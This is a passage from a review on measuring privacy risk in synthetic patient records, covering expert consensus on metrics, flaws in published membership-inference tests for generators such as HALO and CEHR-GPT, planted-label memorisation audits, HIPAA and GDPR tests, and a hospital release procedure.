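Privacy evaluation is little better for data with a time dimension. *Methods for Generating and Evaluating Synthetic Longitudinal Patient Data*, another review, found that 19 studies (53%) addressed privacy. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* lists an average attack AUC of about 0.50 and a minimum distance to closest record (DCR) of at least 0 as its privacy targets. Every file meets the second target because a distance cannot be negative.

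### The consensus framework

A panel of 13 privacy experts tried to settle which measures to use. Pilgram and colleagues had them rate statements anonymously in three rounds in 2024, and ten of the final 11 statements won agreement. An earlier section described the panel's view of attribute inference. This table adds the rest:

| Measure or practice | The panel's position |
|---|---|
| Similarity scores on their own | Reject |
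| Testing only patients chosen in advance as vulnerable | Reject; test every record |
| Reporting $\varepsilon$ as the measure of risk | Reject unless $\varepsilon$ is close to 0; otherwise run the usual attacks too |
| Membership inference | Accept if the test matches the attacker whom the hospital has in mind |
| F1 score for membership | Accept only in comparison with guessing |
| The attacker's knowledge | State which columns the attacker knows |
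| Results from one synthetic file | Also report the average and spread over several files when judging a generator |

Pilgram and colleagues give three reasons for not using similarity between synthetic and real records to measure privacy risk. A synthetic record does no harm if it resembles a patient nobody could identify. A synthetic record that is the nearest to many patients poses a different risk from one that is the nearest to a single patient. A record can also match a patient on the columns an attacker knows, such as age and sex, but have the wrong values in the sensitive columns.

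The experiment by Yao and colleagues supports the panel's rule against testing only chosen patients. They first chose 100 people with a score designed to predict vulnerability, but when they attacked all 1,000, they found many exposed people whom the score had missed. Attacking everyone is also consistent with the evidence that outliers are the most exposed, since it includes them.

The framework does not address how to choose between AUC, F1 and other ways of summarising an attack, which Pilgram and colleagues list as a subject for research. A hospital could therefore follow all ten recommendations and still report an average that hides a few fully exposed patients. Some panel members have a commercial interest in the field. Khaled El Emam, who led the study with Pilgram, owns shares in a company that bought his synthetic-data firm.

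### Why F1 depends on the share of members

The recommendation on F1 comes from work by El Emam and colleagues, who were then at that firm. F1 includes precision, which depends on the share of tested people who are members. As explained earlier, that share should match the population's, $n/N$, where $n$ is the number of training patients and $N$ is the size of the population they came from.

An attacker without any synthetic data could simply call everyone a member, which gives

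$$F_{\max} = \frac{2\,n/N}{1 + n/N}$$

They subtract this baseline and rescale the rest:

$$M = \frac{F - F_{\max}}{1 - F_{\max}}$$

An $M$ of 0 means that the synthetic data add nothing to naive guessing, and they accept values up to 0.2, as earlier researchers did. The panel considered the same limit but could not agree on it, and this was the only one of the 11 statements that ended in uncertainty.

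The table applies the formulas to two hypothetical attacks. Attack A identifies 60% of members and wrongly labels 20% of non-members as members. Attack B identifies 10% of members and never labels a non-member as a member.

| Share of members, $n/N$ | F1 from accusing everyone | Attack A: F1 | Attack A: $M$ | Attack B: F1 | Attack B: $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
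| 20% | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.18 | −1.45 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 0.73 | −1.45 | 0.18 | −6.36 |

Attack A separates members from non-members equally well in every row, but its F1 ranges from 0.19 to 0.73. Its $M$ exceeds the limit only when a fifth of the population is in the training data. Attack B's $M$ never exceeds the limit, although the attack would identify 3,720 of medGAN's 37,200 training patients with certainty. El Emam and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes average performance, not the worst case.

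The score therefore depends heavily on the choice of population. When El Emam and colleagues scored synthetic versions of seven cancer trials, they took similar trials in the same regions and years as the population. Six scores were negative and the highest was 0.052. The lowest, −1.42, was for a trial that included 773 of the 1,310 people in its population, where accusing everyone already gives an F1 of 0.74. They advise using a lower figure when the population size is uncertain, because that raises the estimated risk. A smaller population does raise F1, but it also raises the baseline, and in the table Attack A's $M$ falls from 0.25 to −1.45 as the share of members grows. A hospital should calculate the score for several plausible populations and report them all.

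### Four tests called membership inference

Even tests with the same name can measure different things. Stibbe and colleagues took apart the membership tests that the developers of four autoregressive generators had published. All four results are close to 0.5, the value for guessing:

| Generator | What the test compares | Who counts as a member | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptEHR | How surprising a patient's visits are to a model trained on the synthetic data | A trained classifier decides | AUC 0.505 |
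| HALO | The codes in each visit, in order | The half of the patients closest to a synthetic record | Accuracy 0.501 (outpatient), 0.492 (inpatient) |
| CEHR-GPT | One row per patient with age, sex, race and codes | Anyone within a fixed distance | Accuracy 0.4997 |
| RawMed | A table of the patient's last events, token by token | Anyone within a distance that the developers did not report | Accuracy 0.498 and 0.497 |

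HALO's rule calls half of the patients members, whatever the data look like. Suppose HALO had copied 2% of its training patients exactly and leaked nothing about the others. The copied patients would all be in the closest half and be called members, but ordinary patients would fill the rest of that half, so accuracy in a balanced test would rise only to about 0.505. The published accuracies of 0.501 and 0.492 therefore can't be used to tell such a generator from a safe one.

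CEHR-GPT's rule for inferring membership is too strict. It calls a patient a member if the squared distance to a synthetic record is below 5, and only 7% of records are that close. Even if all of them were members, accuracy on a balanced test could not exceed 57%. The limit is also the same for short and long histories. Each differing code adds 1 to the distance, so a patient with three codes matches easily, while a patient with 60 hardly ever does. Differing in both sex and race adds 4, and one differing code then rules out a match.

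RawMed's test splits numbers into digits. Its developers have not released the attack code, but if the code counts differing tokens, it gives one wrong digit in a laboratory value the same weight as a different drug.

Because the four procedures have so little in common, nobody can use the results to rank the generators.

### Planted labels

Stibbe and colleagues propose borrowing a test from research on large language models. Before training, the tester adds a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. The label has nothing to do with the patient's health, so a model can predict it only if it has memorized that patient's record. In other attribute inference tests, a correct guess may come from medical knowledge instead.

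After training, the tester feeds in Anna's history and records the probability $\pi$ that the model gives to her true label rather than the other one. Her score is $\mu = 2\pi - 1$. A model that has not memorised her label may still strongly favour one label, but across many patients it favours the right label as often as the wrong one. The tester therefore counts the patients with a score above 0.95, subtracts the number with a score below −0.95, and divides by the total number of patients.

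They tried this on a model that they had forced to memorise. It had 49.5 million parameters and trained for 10,000 steps on only 1,000 patients from MIMIC-IV, half with each label:

| | Training patients (1,000) | Held-out patients (28,560) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.969 | −0.002 |
| Excess of scores above 0.95 | 0.925 | −0.001 |

The audit thus detects extreme memorisation and does not flag patients whose records were not used in training. Given the earlier part of a training patient's record, the same model also filled in events 401 to 500, with accuracy that approached 100% as the tester supplied more of the record. For held-out patients, accuracy stayed much lower and barely improved.

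The experiment shows less about ordinary generators. Stibbe and colleagues intend the model for about 230,000 patients, and nobody yet knows what the scores would be at that size. Nearly all the training patients scored close to 1, so the results could not show whether patients with higher scores are also easier to reconstruct. A model that has memorized a label would not necessarily reveal a diagnosis. The test also requires the model's internal probabilities, so the hospital can use it, but it does not show what an outsider with only the synthetic file could do.

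medGAN does not predict the next event, but a builder could adapt the idea by adding a column of coin tosses to the training data. For each patient, the tester finds the synthetic record closest in the other columns and checks whether its coin toss agrees. Without a leak, the two agree half of the time. The builder would drop the column before releasing anything.

### The legal tests

The US Privacy Rule's two routes to de-identification fit synthetic records awkwardly. medGAN's records contain almost none of the identifiers on Safe Harbor's list, but neither do the real records it was trained on, so the absence of those identifiers is no evidence that the generator protects anyone. Safe Harbor also requires the hospital to have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient, which a hospital could hardly claim if its own tests had singled out patients.

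HIPAA's expert determination method fits synthetic records better than its Safe Harbor method. The expert must find only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the release, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results. HHS's guidance gives no number for "very small". The rule addresses identifying a person and does not mention membership inference, so the expert must decide how much weight to give that attack.

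The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not apply to anonymous data. Under its recital 26, data are anonymous only if neither the hospital nor anyone else could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and technology available. The GDPR has no list of identifiers to remove. Scassola and colleagues summarise the risks as isolating one person's record, linking records of the same person, and deducing a sensitive fact from other facts (attribute inference). Training a generator on patients' records is itself processing of health data, so a hospital needs a legal basis for that step even if the output is anonymous.

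Regulators do not treat synthetic data as anonymous by default. Pilgram and colleagues compare guidance from three of them. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office wrote in 2023 that synthetic data "does not inherently provide output privacy" and told organisations to examine how identifiable people are in it. Singapore's regulator advised organisations in 2024 to assess the risk of re-identification. South Korea's regulator decided the same year that fully synthetic data may be anonymous or only pseudonymous, depending on how safe tests show it to be.

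Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Position*, report a similar stance among European data protection authorities, which reject blanket claims of anonymity and want each case assessed. They also report that the authorities rarely require attack tests, a description of the attacker or a numerical limit. By contrast, some American state laws classify synthetic data as non-personal when it lacks direct identifiers, and Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 Utah statute as an example. Such a law does not exempt a hospital from HIPAA.

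*Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* (Baschet, Marque and colleagues, 2026) found no clear legislation specific to synthetic health data and no harmonised criteria for accepting synthetic patients as evidence about drugs or devices. No regulator in these accounts specifies which attack a hospital's synthetic records must withstand or what score they must reach. Singapore's guidance takes its thresholds from older work on identity disclosure and states that they may not suit synthetic data. A hospital therefore has to set its own limit and be able to defend it.

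### A release procedure

The order of the following steps matters, because each one determines what the next has to cover.

1. **Decide who will receive the records and why.** Named researchers who sign a contract not to attack the data are a smaller danger than anyone with a web browser. The purpose also sets the quality required. Engineers who test software need only tables of the right shape, which independent sampling can supply once the hospital has dropped the rare codes. The hospital should then describe its attacker: what this person already knows about a patient, and what they would learn from membership.

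2. **Decide exactly what to release.** The default should be one file of synthetic records, no larger than the purpose requires. The hospital keeps the generator's parameters, deletes the discriminator and encoder, and offers no service that generates records on request or reports similarity scores. It should not filter out exact matches after generation. If the generator copies too much, the remedy is to retrain it.

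3. **Set the limits, then test.** Before training, the hospital puts aside patients for comparison, keeping all of one person's records on the same side. It writes down how many patients an attack may identify with confidence before it will stop the release. A similarity score comes first, as a cheap alarm. Next come membership attacks on every training patient, each with the access that the recipients will have, and with a synthetic file as large as the planned one. The hospital discards any attack that fails when it receives the real training data. For attribute inference, it runs the same attack on held-out patients and counts only the difference. The results should include members found at a very low false positive rate, and separate figures for patients with rare diagnoses and for small demographic groups. Retraining the generator a few hundred times gives a risk for each patient, and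 where that takes too long, ReMIA and a planted column are the next best choices.

4. **Decide between differential privacy, controlled access and no release.** The tests above can reveal a leak but cannot rule one out, so their results justify only releases in which a missed leak would do limited harm:

| Situation | Condition for release |
|---|---|
| Software testing | Independent sampling without rare codes |
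| Named researchers, many patients, common diagnoses | A contract, and every test within its limit |
| Public download | Differential privacy for each patient at a small $\varepsilon$, and an audit of the code |
| Release of the generator itself | The same as for a public download, plus attacks that use its parameters |
| Membership reveals a diagnosis, or only a few thousand patients | Differential privacy, or access inside the hospital's own secure system |
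| Research on rare diseases or the size of a treatment's effect | Access to real records inside the secure system |

Differential privacy would remove most of what the researchers in the last row need. They can still use a differentially private synthetic file to write and debug their programs, which the hospital then runs on the real records.

5. **Document the decision.** The file should contain the description of the attacker, the columns this attacker knows, the population sizes behind any membership score, the limits and when the hospital set them, and every result, including the bad ones. If the generator has differential privacy, the file should also state $\varepsilon$, $\delta$, what counts as one record, and every use of the real data, from the list of columns to the choice of the best run. An American hospital that uses expert determination needs most of this anyway. A vendor's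 security certificate does not replace it. Zhao and colleagues note that two common ones, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, assess how a company handles data and not whether its synthetic records leak.

The hospital should also securely store a copy of the released file, the generator and the list of training patients. When someone publishes a stronger attack, the hospital can run it on the released file, stop further downloads if the attack succeeds, and identify the patients it has to inform.
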